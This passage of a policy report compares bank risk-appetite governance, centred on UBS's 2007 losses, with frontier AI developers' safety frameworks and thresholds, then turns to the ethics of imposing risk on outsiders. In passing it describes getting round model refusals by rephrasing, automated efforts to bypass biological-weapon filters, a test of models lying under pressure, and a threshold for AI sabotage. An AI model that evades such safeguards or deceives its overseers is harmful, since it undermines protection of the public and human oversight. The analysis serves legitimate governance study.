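The reports to senior managers also left out any position that staff regarded as fully hedged, even though some of the hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. If a holding of 1 billion dollars were hedged against the first 3 per cent and lost 400 million, the hedge would pay 30 million and the bank would bear the other 370 million.

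The capital requirement gave little protection either. Under international practice at the time, regulators based the capital required for these positions on VaR and the rating, so the requirement was small. A regulator's limit that relies on the firm's own measurements can fail at the same time as the firm's internal limit.

UBS's top executives relied chiefly on stress tests. Their staff based the tests on historical statistics and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The CDO desk was convinced it could sell or hedge its 50 billion dollars of super senior securities at short notice. The unit that managed the bank's spare cash had also bought AAA mortgage and consumer-loan securities, and thought it could sell them at an acceptable price within a month. UBS had to write down those securities by 1.99 billion.

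A cruder limit, such as a ceiling on the face value of a holding, might have worked better. It needs no ratings, price history or view of the housing market, and a holding of 50 billion dollars would have exceeded almost any ceiling. Most of the business lines had no such limit. *How UBS came undone* (Fortune, 2008) quotes the bank's admission in the shareholder report that in 2006 and 2007 it had "no aggregate notional limits" on the assets it was holding while it put new CDOs together. Senior managers had discussed a cap on the bank's total assets since 2005, but a risk committee turned down hard limits in March 2007, and the bank did not adopt them until the middle of that year.

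The trade also depended on size. UBS lent money to all its businesses on the same cheap terms, which let the desk profit from the small gap between its borrowing cost and the interest on the securities. If that gap were 0.2 percentage points (an invented figure), a $50 billion holding would earn $100 million a year. The write-downs on super senior securities came to $21.7 billion, more than 200 years of income at that rate.

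UBS had several warnings. Some competitors began to cut back in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's own research analysts reported signs of trouble in the subprime market, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. After an internal hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, lost money on similar assets, internal auditors warned a senior risk committee how quickly the lower layers of a CDO could be wiped out. The committee asked for an in-depth review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, staff had reviewed the largest set of hedges one transaction at a time, when UBS already held the securities and there was little left to decide.

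The Commission found no evidence that managers knowingly ran incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses, or that risk staff saw the danger and ignored it. UBS conceded, as Swissinfo reported, that incentives to bring in revenue without proper regard for risk had contributed to the losses. Those incentives could have contributed without anyone knowingly taking such risks, because people whose pay and standing depend on growth have little reason to question a measurement that makes growth look safe. The Commission noted that traders found the checks tedious and obstructive, and that risk staff tended to carry them out as quickly and sparingly as possible.

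This evidence has limits. The magazine CFO reported that 20 UBS lawyers had conducted the bank's internal investigation, and the Commission observed that the bank had not tried to weigh the causes against each other. The Commission made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's account, but it had supervised UBS while the position grew and acknowledged that supervisors had also failed to see the risks in time. It wrote that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would play out or how fast, although the competitors that had begun to withdraw in 2006 presumably foresaw at least part of it.

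Other banks made a similar mistake about their funding. Many funded hard-to-sell assets with loans they had to renew every few days, or even every night. Most tracked how many months their cash would cover their contractual payments. The Senior Supervisors Group pointed out that this measure left out much of what drained cash in the crisis, such as demands for extra collateral and banks' support for investment funds they had sponsored, even where no contract required it. Several borrowers had no effective limit on how many hard-to-sell securities they financed in one large overnight lending market. The US investment bank Bear Stearns relied heavily on such loans, and when its lenders lost confidence in March 2008, it had to sell itself.

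### What happens when a business reaches its limit

A limit restrains a business line only if reaching it has consequences. The Senior Supervisors Group found that many risk appetite statements did not set out what the bank would do after a breach or a loss of capital. The decision then fell to people already under pressure, often after a business line had asked to take more risk.

Fortune reported that in the second quarter of 2007 UBS's CDO desk ignored the bank's internal market analysis, bought billions of dollars more of mortgage-backed CDOs and asked for higher limits. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission said managers had only considered asking. An internal paper from May 2007 forecast growth that would need a substantially higher VaR limit. In both accounts, the managers started from the growth they wanted and treated the limit as adjustable.

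Eight increases of 10 per cent more than double a risk limit, and each can look reasonable by itself even if nobody would have agreed to double the limit at the outset. The Senior Supervisors Group warned in 2010 that a risk appetite framework loses its value if a firm keeps adapting it to justify each new opportunity. It advised firms to document every change, so that directors would recognise that they had decided to accept more risk.

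Some banks in the 2013 review let a business exceed its own limit as long as the whole bank stayed within its risk appetite, while others allowed no exceptions. The looser rule makes sense if the bank's total risk is measured accurately. It would have offered little protection at UBS, because the reports on the whole bank omitted the same positions as the reports on the desk.

There is also a good argument against enforcing a limit immediately. When markets fall, a desk can breach its limit without buying anything, as the bond traders did in the earlier example. Selling at once may mean accepting a very low price, and when many banks sell together, they push prices down for everyone. The supervisors described this danger in the overnight lending market, where the failure of a large borrower could force lenders to sell the securities they held as collateral. A bank that rigidly enforces its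 own limit can make things worse for outsiders.

One firm in the 2010 interviews responded sensibly when it breached its VaR limit at the height of the crisis. The business asked the board for a higher limit, but the board's risk committee refused and instead gave the traders time to sell. The committee's chair discussed progress with the chief risk officer every week until the firm was back within the limit.

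### Harm that is hard to measure

Some risks have no market price, such as *operational risk*, the risk of loss from mistakes, fraud and failed systems, and *reputational risk*, the risk of loss when customers or the public think badly of the bank. The Financial Stability Board found in 2013 that some of the less developed frameworks covered both poorly. It did not count the banks concerned, so the scale of the problem is uncertain.

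Nearly all the firms the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed in 2010 tried to include reputation in their frameworks, but they often found it hard to quantify. Some tracked press headlines or paid for surveys. About a third had a committee for reputational risk, and several had identified businesses or countries they would avoid altogether.

Headlines and surveys usually reflect harm only after someone has noticed it. They also measure damage to the bank's reputation, which may have little to do with how much people have suffered. Suppose a bank sells unsuitable loans to 10,000 customers and each loses 5,000 dollars. The customers lose 50 million dollars in total, but the bank's reputation suffers only if the losses become public. A bank that is good at avoiding publicity could therefore report low reputational risk while doing a great deal of harm.

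Leaving such risks out can hurt the bank as well. The Financial Stability Board concluded that banks had severely underestimated reputational risk before the crisis, and that ordinary consumer products such as home loans had proved able to destabilise the financial system. Many banks now pay more attention to what they sell and to whom. But only a few of the banks in its review had linked staff assessments to their main risk objectives, so an employee who sold unsuitable products could still get a good annual appraisal.

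### Banks whose limits worked

Self-imposed limits did sometimes prevent losses. One firm told the Senior Supervisors Group that its risk appetite statement required the board and senior managers to understand every risk and be able to manage it. The firm gave up a profitable business because nobody understood its risks well enough, and that business later caused significant losses at other firms. Another firm halved its subprime assets because its policy was to shrink activities outside its main business. When the crisis came, it held fewer of these assets and understood the remaining ones better.

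Both firms followed plain rules that did not depend on an estimate of probability, so neither needed to predict a housing crash. UBS had plenty of risk data and drew the wrong conclusion from it. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where estimates of the chance of disaster are much weaker than a bank's estimates of trading losses. A developer could adopt a rule against releasing anything whose dangers its directors cannot explain, but it might not keep to the rule when a profitable model was ready.

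These stories deserve little weight. The firms told them about themselves after the event, and the supervisors did not name the firms. A firm that gave up a badly understood business and then saw its rivals profit from it would have had less reason to mention it. Some firms, usually those with less developed frameworks, could not name any decision that their framework had changed. That could be because good frameworks improve decisions, or because cautious managers both wrote better frameworks and took fewer risks, with the frameworks themselves making little difference.

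The comparisons between firms have the same weakness. The supervisors' interviews on funding suggested that the least affected firms had been disciplined enough to resist excessive short-term borrowing before the crisis, but their managers may have had that discipline with or without a written risk appetite. Beltratti and Stulz also found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, which is a further reason not to assume that a board that appears well designed will take less risk.

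On balance, the evidence suggests that an engaged board with clear rules can stop particular bad bets, and that a firm without such a board may not notice it is making them. Nobody knows how much of the damage in 2008 better frameworks would have prevented.

### What to check in any firm

The table lists requests, based on the banks' failures, that an examiner could make of any firm, including an AI developer. The examiner should ask for records as well as assurances, because all 20 banks gave themselves full marks for governance roles and responsibilities in early 2009.

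| Failure | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Directors do not know how much risk the firm is running | Board papers that compare current risk with the approved level |
| Limits have no total | One figure or rule for the whole firm, and an explanation of how the separate limits fit within it |
| The main measure leaves out a danger | A simpler second measure, and a list of everything that the main one counts as zero |
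| Tests assume mild conditions | The harsher scenarios that staff rejected, with their reasons |
| Limits rise on request | A log of breaches and requested increases, including refusals |
| Approval comes after the commitment | The dates of both |
| Nobody follows up a warning | The date it reached senior managers, and what they did next |
| Hard-to-measure harm drops out | A profitable activity that the firm gave up because of such harm |

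Better governance could fix all of these failures, but not a risk appetite that was too high for people outside the firm. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, hedge funds that had left assets with its London business could not get them back. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors in full, which set off a run on similar funds. Lending between banks also collapsed, particularly in Europe. Even a perfectly run Lehman would have had no reason to count most of these losses when it set its risk appetite.

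The Swiss public also took on risk from UBS, though it had no say in the limits that allowed the bank to accumulate its bad assets. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that the Swiss central bank had created a fund to take up to $39.1 billion of these assets, after first planning for $60 billion.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had broken banking law because it had neither assessed its mortgage positions correctly nor adequately limited them. But it did not object to the bank's earlier refusal to cap its total assets, which it considered a legitimate business judgement. The Commission was asking whether UBS had managed its risks properly, which is a separate question from whether Switzerland should have to live with a bank that took so much risk. The bank's board was in no position to answer that second question for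 the country.

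## The risk tolerances AI developers have set for themselves

The hypothetical bank summed up its risk appetite in one figure, a maximum loss of 1.5 billion in a severe year. Anthropic's safety framework has no such figure. The company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, describes the precautions it plans for each, and promises to explain publicly why it considers the remaining risk worth taking. Other frontier developers have published similar documents, and readers usually have to infer how much risk each company will accept. Some developers call that level a risk tolerance, but it is a risk appetite as this report uses the terms.

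### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version since September 2023, took effect on 8 July 2026. Compliance is voluntary. The policy covers catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms AI could cause, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A footnote puts the scale for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons at COVID-19 or worse, but the policy sets no minimum number of deaths, so a reader can't tell whether a disaster that killed 10,000 people would count.

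Anthropic names four capability thresholds. The first is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and the second is a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers systems that can automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research.

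For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks every developer should do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own plans. On weapons, for example, it says a developer should make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is the closest Anthropic comes to a limit on risk, but it does not define "significantly", and it writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

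Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The table compares these arrangements with those the Financial Stability Board recommends for banks.

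| | Bank | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Losses to the bank | Catastrophic harm to the world |
| Level of risk | A maximum for each material risk and for the total | Four capability thresholds, with no probability and no total |
| Who decides | The board approves the appetite, and managers work within it | The board approves the policy, and two executives judge the risk |
| Who can change it | The board, with a supervisor watching | The board, after consulting the Trust |
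| After a breach | Managers tell the risk officer and, if it is serious, the board and the supervisor | The company investigates and tells the board if it is serious; telling the public is optional |

Anthropic compares well with a bank in the first row. A bank's risk appetite statement leaves out most harm to outsiders, whereas Anthropic aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", and each Risk Report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. This standard corresponds to society's break-even point in the earlier formulas, which can be much stricter than the firm's. But Anthropic estimates every quantity in the calculation, and it earns the profit if it finds that the benefits justify the risks.

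The company also decides what to do about its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the added risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. That may have been sensible, and a bank examiner would give Anthropic credit for publishing the lapse, but would also want to scrutinize a limit that a firm relaxed after missing it.

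### Four other approaches

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a framework in 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions are a better guide to the kinds of limits companies use than to each company's exact current rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines the size of the harm more clearly than Anthropic's policy does. It covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the imagined disaster with 10,000 deaths would count. But a risk threshold also needs a likelihood, and OpenAI did not say how likely such a disaster could be before it would hold a model back. It set "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one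 at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A governance body inside the company judges whether the case for safety is good enough to release the model.

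Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 bases its limits on whether a model would "uniquely enable" particular disasters, such as the release of a biological weapon. A model doesn't meet this test if an attacker could do the same thing with existing tools. If a model does meet it and Meta cannot reduce the danger, Meta stops development. If a model would give significant help without enabling the disaster, Meta keeps it inside the company.

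xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has numbers. The company's model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests on dangerous subjects, and should be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test of whether it lies under pressure. These are measurements of the model's behaviour in tests, and they do not show how likely anyone is to be harmed. At a rate of 1 in 20, someone who rephrased a request 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer, if each attempt were independent.

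None of the four companies gave outsiders a vote on the level of risk.

### How a capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold

Suppose a developer wants to keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 1,000. It would have to estimate how many people will try, how many will get past its safeguards, and how likely each of them is to succeed. Nobody has good data on any of these. But the developer can test how much its model knows about weapons, so it uses a level of ability as a substitute for a level of risk. It assumes the risk is acceptable without special safeguards until the model passes that level, then adds safeguards and assumes they bring the risk back down.

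Some invented numbers show what this leaves out. Suppose 50 people attempt an attack each year. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance with the model's full help. Anyone blocked by the safeguards still attempts the attack, but without AI.

| Situation | Chance of a successful attack in a year |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.05% |
| Model with safeguards that stop 99% of attackers | 0.1% |
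| Model with safeguards that stop 90% of attackers | 0.5% |
| Model without safeguards | 5% |

The model's ability is the same in the last three rows, so testing it would give the same result, but the risk differs by a factor of 50. Only the safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attackers keep the risk within the developer's limit, and only barely. A promise of "strong" safeguards could mean either 90 or 99 per cent.

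The risk also depends on the number of attackers. If 500 people tried instead of 50, every figure in the table would be about ten times higher, even though the model would not have crossed any new threshold. With the best safeguards, the risk would be about 1 in 100.

Developers' safety frameworks lack a calculation that connects a model's abilities and safeguards to the harm it could cause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend that developers first state a risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. For each measured sign of danger, developers should then specify how well the safeguards must perform and show why the combination keeps the risk within the tolerance. In the paper's example, a developer would commit to stopping 99 per cent of attackers once its model raised their chance of success to 1 in 1,000.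 Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it picks, but outsiders have trouble examining that level or noticing when it rises.

Capability thresholds also can't be added up. A bank can total its limits because they are all measured in money, but there is no common unit for help with weapons, sabotage and faster research. A developer could be just below all its thresholds without knowing its total risk.

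The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test what a model can do before release, whereas a probability of disaster may be little more than a guess. That advantage is shrinking. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

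### Marginal risk and what rivals are doing

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds over a chosen baseline. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer can instead compare its model with what its rivals already offer, but that baseline rises whenever a rival releases something more dangerous.

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 0.1 per cent. Five developers each release five models under a rule that no release may raise the risk by more than a tenth. The table shows the total risk if every release raises it by the full tenth.

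| Releases so far | Total risk, if the allowance is a tenth of the current risk | Total risk, if the allowance is a tenth of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| 25 | 1.08% | 0.35% |

With the moving baseline, the risk ends up almost 11 times higher, even though every developer has followed its rule. The fixed baseline slows the increase but doesn't stop it, because nobody has limited the total. A bank's board can limit the total risk across its trading desks, but no developer has that authority over its rivals.

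Some developers also allow themselves to lower their safety requirements when a rival's safeguards are weaker. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

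The reasoning is plausible. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60 per cent. Attackers who fail with OpenAI's model can try the rival's, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent fewer attacks than before. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. But if the rival later strengthened its safeguards or a government made it withdraw the model, OpenAI's model would be the easier one to misuse. The conditions help, especially the public announcement, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

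Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the rewritten policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic could have written an exception for that situation and kept the commitment in force until it arose.

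The current policy has some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also cover competitors' models, the benefits of going ahead, and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

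Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the hardest case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

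Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as comparing the risks from its models with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its rivals can also call the risks from Anthropic's models unavoidable, as in the earlier example of two competing firms.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 developers' frameworks against established risk management practice. They used 65 weighted criteria, covering how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

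All 12 developers scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already identified. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider", and it was unclear who had the final say.

The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best developer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It would score 75 per cent in governance, against a median of 20. In risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance, it would score only 39 per cent, against a median of 17. Developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. For instance, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, but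 Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Copying would do much less for risk tolerance, because no developer had set a good example.

Some developers had also weakened their commitments or made them less specific, without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a lower standard. Anthropic keeps a log, so outsiders can judge individual changes. In May 2025, it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the standard was mainly meant to prevent misuse by large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that risk. The explanation is reasonable, but the standard became easier to meet. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent predates its February 2026 rewrite.

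The scores are rough. The researchers measured only whether a commitment was present, not its quality or whether the company kept it. Three of the researchers, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, had also helped write the framework that supplied the criteria, so a developer that disagreed with that framework might score badly for reasons that have little to do with safety. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on the researchers' judgement, because a reader can check whether a document states a probability of harm.

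Some of these gaps would be much easier to close than others. In their 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and failure to apply agreed methods. A developer without a risk officer is failing to apply an agreed method, and could appoint one next month. Estimating the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack is partly an unsolved scientific problem. Measuring risk against competitors conflicts with established practice, at least in banking, where the Financial Stability Board tells banks not to simply adopt their competitors' limits. Ziosi and colleagues also note that in standard risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses the risk.

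### Anthropic reaches its threshold

A developer meets Anthropic's threshold for AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal pace. In the second case, automated research must plausibly have contributed a lot to the doubling, and the doubling must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and better methods together amount to a ninefold increase. Twice that pace would fit two years' progress into one, an increase of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

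On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised this definition to clarify that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress constant or slower. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

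Anthropic made the next announcement in documents for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's stock market filing. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of its existing models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

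Counting expected progress makes the limit stricter. Test results show that research has sped up only after that research has happened. UBS lost money in 2007 by relying on measurements that lagged behind the danger. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

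Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training. Its plans for that point include doing ambitious security research, examining its models' behaviour more closely, and keeping comprehensive records of critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company would "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had". (Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.) Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest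 AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

This was a real tightening, and the company chose it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although other news may have moved the price. A bank's board can also lower a limit mid-year, and its supervisor would usually welcome that. The difference from a bank will matter more in January, when Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and alignment have improved enough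 to start training.

### The case for letting developers write their own policies

A developer can change its policy much faster than a legislature can change a law, whether the change clarifies the policy or loosens it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. One revision came after readers complained that a doubling of progress could mean a doubling of either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Correcting the same ambiguity in a statute might take a year or more.

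Developers also know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its filters on biological weapons, and compared the results with those of its own programmes that pay outsiders to do the same. The goal was for the system to at least match the outsiders, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met it on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. A regulator writing a rule on such filters would have to get much of its information from the companies. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, so its finding is weaker evidence than an independent examiner's would be.

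People can also hold a company to a policy it has published. Stelling and colleagues could score the frameworks only because developers had published them, and an employee who thinks the company is breaking its policy can point to the relevant sentence. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices also spread between companies. He asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, though companies plausibly do compete for researchers in this way. He also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

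Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It does not claim that voluntary policies are enough. Amodei has called for legislation, and has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise sets no threshold for the probability of catastrophe, so two directors could both sincerely support it even if one would stop at a 1 in 10,000 chance and the other only at 1 in 10.

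## Whether developers may decide for people who have not agreed to the risk

Suppose Anthropic's directors agreed to stop if the chance of catastrophe rose above 1 in 10,000. That might be a sensible figure, but a handful of people in California would have chosen it for everyone else, and a farmer in Bolivia who thought it too high would have no way to object. Whether the directors may choose for her is a question of *legitimacy*, the right to make a decision that others must live with even if they disagree with it. This right does not depend on whether the decision is wise or turns out well.

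The case against developers has five premises:

1. Building and releasing frontier models exposes outsiders to a serious risk.
2. Those outsiders have not consented to the risk and cannot get away from it.
3. Nobody could fully compensate them if the worst happened.
4. Imposing such a risk on people needs justification by a procedure that answers to them.
5. A company's internal decision is not such a procedure.

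If all five premises are true, developers must not decide alone how much risk outsiders should bear. Philosophers of risk have raised problems for several of them, mostly with cars, aeroplanes and factories in mind.

### Whether the risk is serious

In the imagined release, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the average person's chance of dying that year rises by only 1 in 800 million. People impose risks of that kind on strangers all the time. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) points out that a right against every slight increase in danger would make society impossible, because nobody could drive through a town. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that if stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, a theory of rights has no natural threshold below which a small probability of harm stops counting.

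The size of a possible disaster matters as well as the average person's risk. Many people would prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, even though the second would cause half as many deaths on average. Hansson considers this extra caution about large disasters morally reasonable.

Small risks also accumulate. If 12 developers each released five models a year for ten years, and each release carried an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 45 per cent. At 1 in 100 per release, a disaster would be almost certain. The premise that the risk is serious is therefore much better supported for the industry as a whole than for a single release, and it is false for a model too weak to do much damage. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is hard to say exactly where a serious risk begins.

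### Consent, and risks that people exchange

A person consents to a risk if she understands roughly what it is, could refuse it without severe hardship, and agrees to it. Volunteers in a drug trial normally meet these conditions. Most outsiders have never dealt with a frontier developer, and even a customer who accepts a chatbot's terms has not agreed to a higher chance of a pandemic. Nobody can escape that risk by moving away, as people who live near a chemical plant sometimes can.

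A lack of consent cannot by itself make a risk wrong, because demanding consent would rule out far too much. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson notes that if consent were required, any resident could forbid her neighbours to drive or to heat their houses with coal. They could do the same to her, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to face risks from other people's actions, which holds unless something outweighs it. Drivers can justify the danger they cause because each accepts the same danger from others in exchange. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. Hansson considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

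| | Driving | Flying over houses | Releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the risk | Anyone near a road | People under the flight path | Potentially everyone |
| Who benefits | Nearly everyone, at least through deliveries | Mainly passengers and airlines | The developer, its customers and perhaps many others |
| Who sets the limit | Public authorities | Public authorities | Largely the developer |
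| Can those at risk do the same to others? | Most adults can | Those who can afford to fly can | Almost nobody can |

Developers can better defend a frontier release by arguing that outsiders also benefit, since it is not an exchange of like for like. A parent whose child recovers because of a drug that AI helped discover might gain far more than she loses from a 1 in 800 million risk. If enough people benefit this way, the release could pass Hansson's test without anyone's consent.

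But the test requires an advantage for each person, so a large total benefit isn't enough. Hansson's example is a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic value to the country exceeds the harm to health. The neighbours bear all the harm and get only a small share of the money. Frontier AI could produce a similar pattern on a larger scale. A subsistence farmer is at least as exposed to an epidemic as a software engineer, probably has worse hospital care, and gets much less from a model that writes code.

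In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting people by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations. Most drivers are in all three groups, if voting for the politicians who write traffic law counts as sharing in the decision. A developer's leaders decide and benefit a great deal, while the farmer faces the risk, may benefit a little and decides nothing. She might still be better off overall, but the people who claim this stand to profit from the decision.

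### Compensation, and when to count a harm

Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than she would have been without the harm, and no payment can do that for someone who has died. Still, societies allow construction, air travel and other activities that will predictably kill a few people, who cannot be compensated either. The impossibility of compensation must therefore matter morally, but it cannot always be decisive.

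Contractualists dispute how much difference it makes. *Contractualism*, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million mild headaches do not add up to a reason for letting someone die. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge objections by each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or by the harm that we can expect someone to end up suffering (the *ex post* view).

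Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the difference with an example about flying. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a 1 in a million chance of a severe injury from falling debris. If we judge flying by the risks beforehand, it is permissible, because each of these people faces a tiny risk and would-be passengers would lose a lot from a ban. But about ten people will probably be hurt, and one of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. If we judge flying by the result, Jeb's complaint is stronger than that of any passenger who would have had to stay on the ground, and flying is permissible only if he receives enough compensation.

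Suppose 500,000 dollars would make up for Jeb's injury. If we judge a risk by people's prospects, a promise to pay that sum to anyone hurt is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Someone who cares only about average outcomes therefore has no reason to prefer the promise to 50 cents in cash. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to hand Jeb his 50 cents and say that the matter was closed.

The sums are even smaller for the imagined AI release. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, a 1 in 800 million risk of death is worth just over one cent. A developer that gave every person on Earth two cents' worth of benefit, 160 million dollars in all, would slightly improve everyone's prospects. On the *ex ante* view, nobody could then complain, including the 10,000 people who might die.

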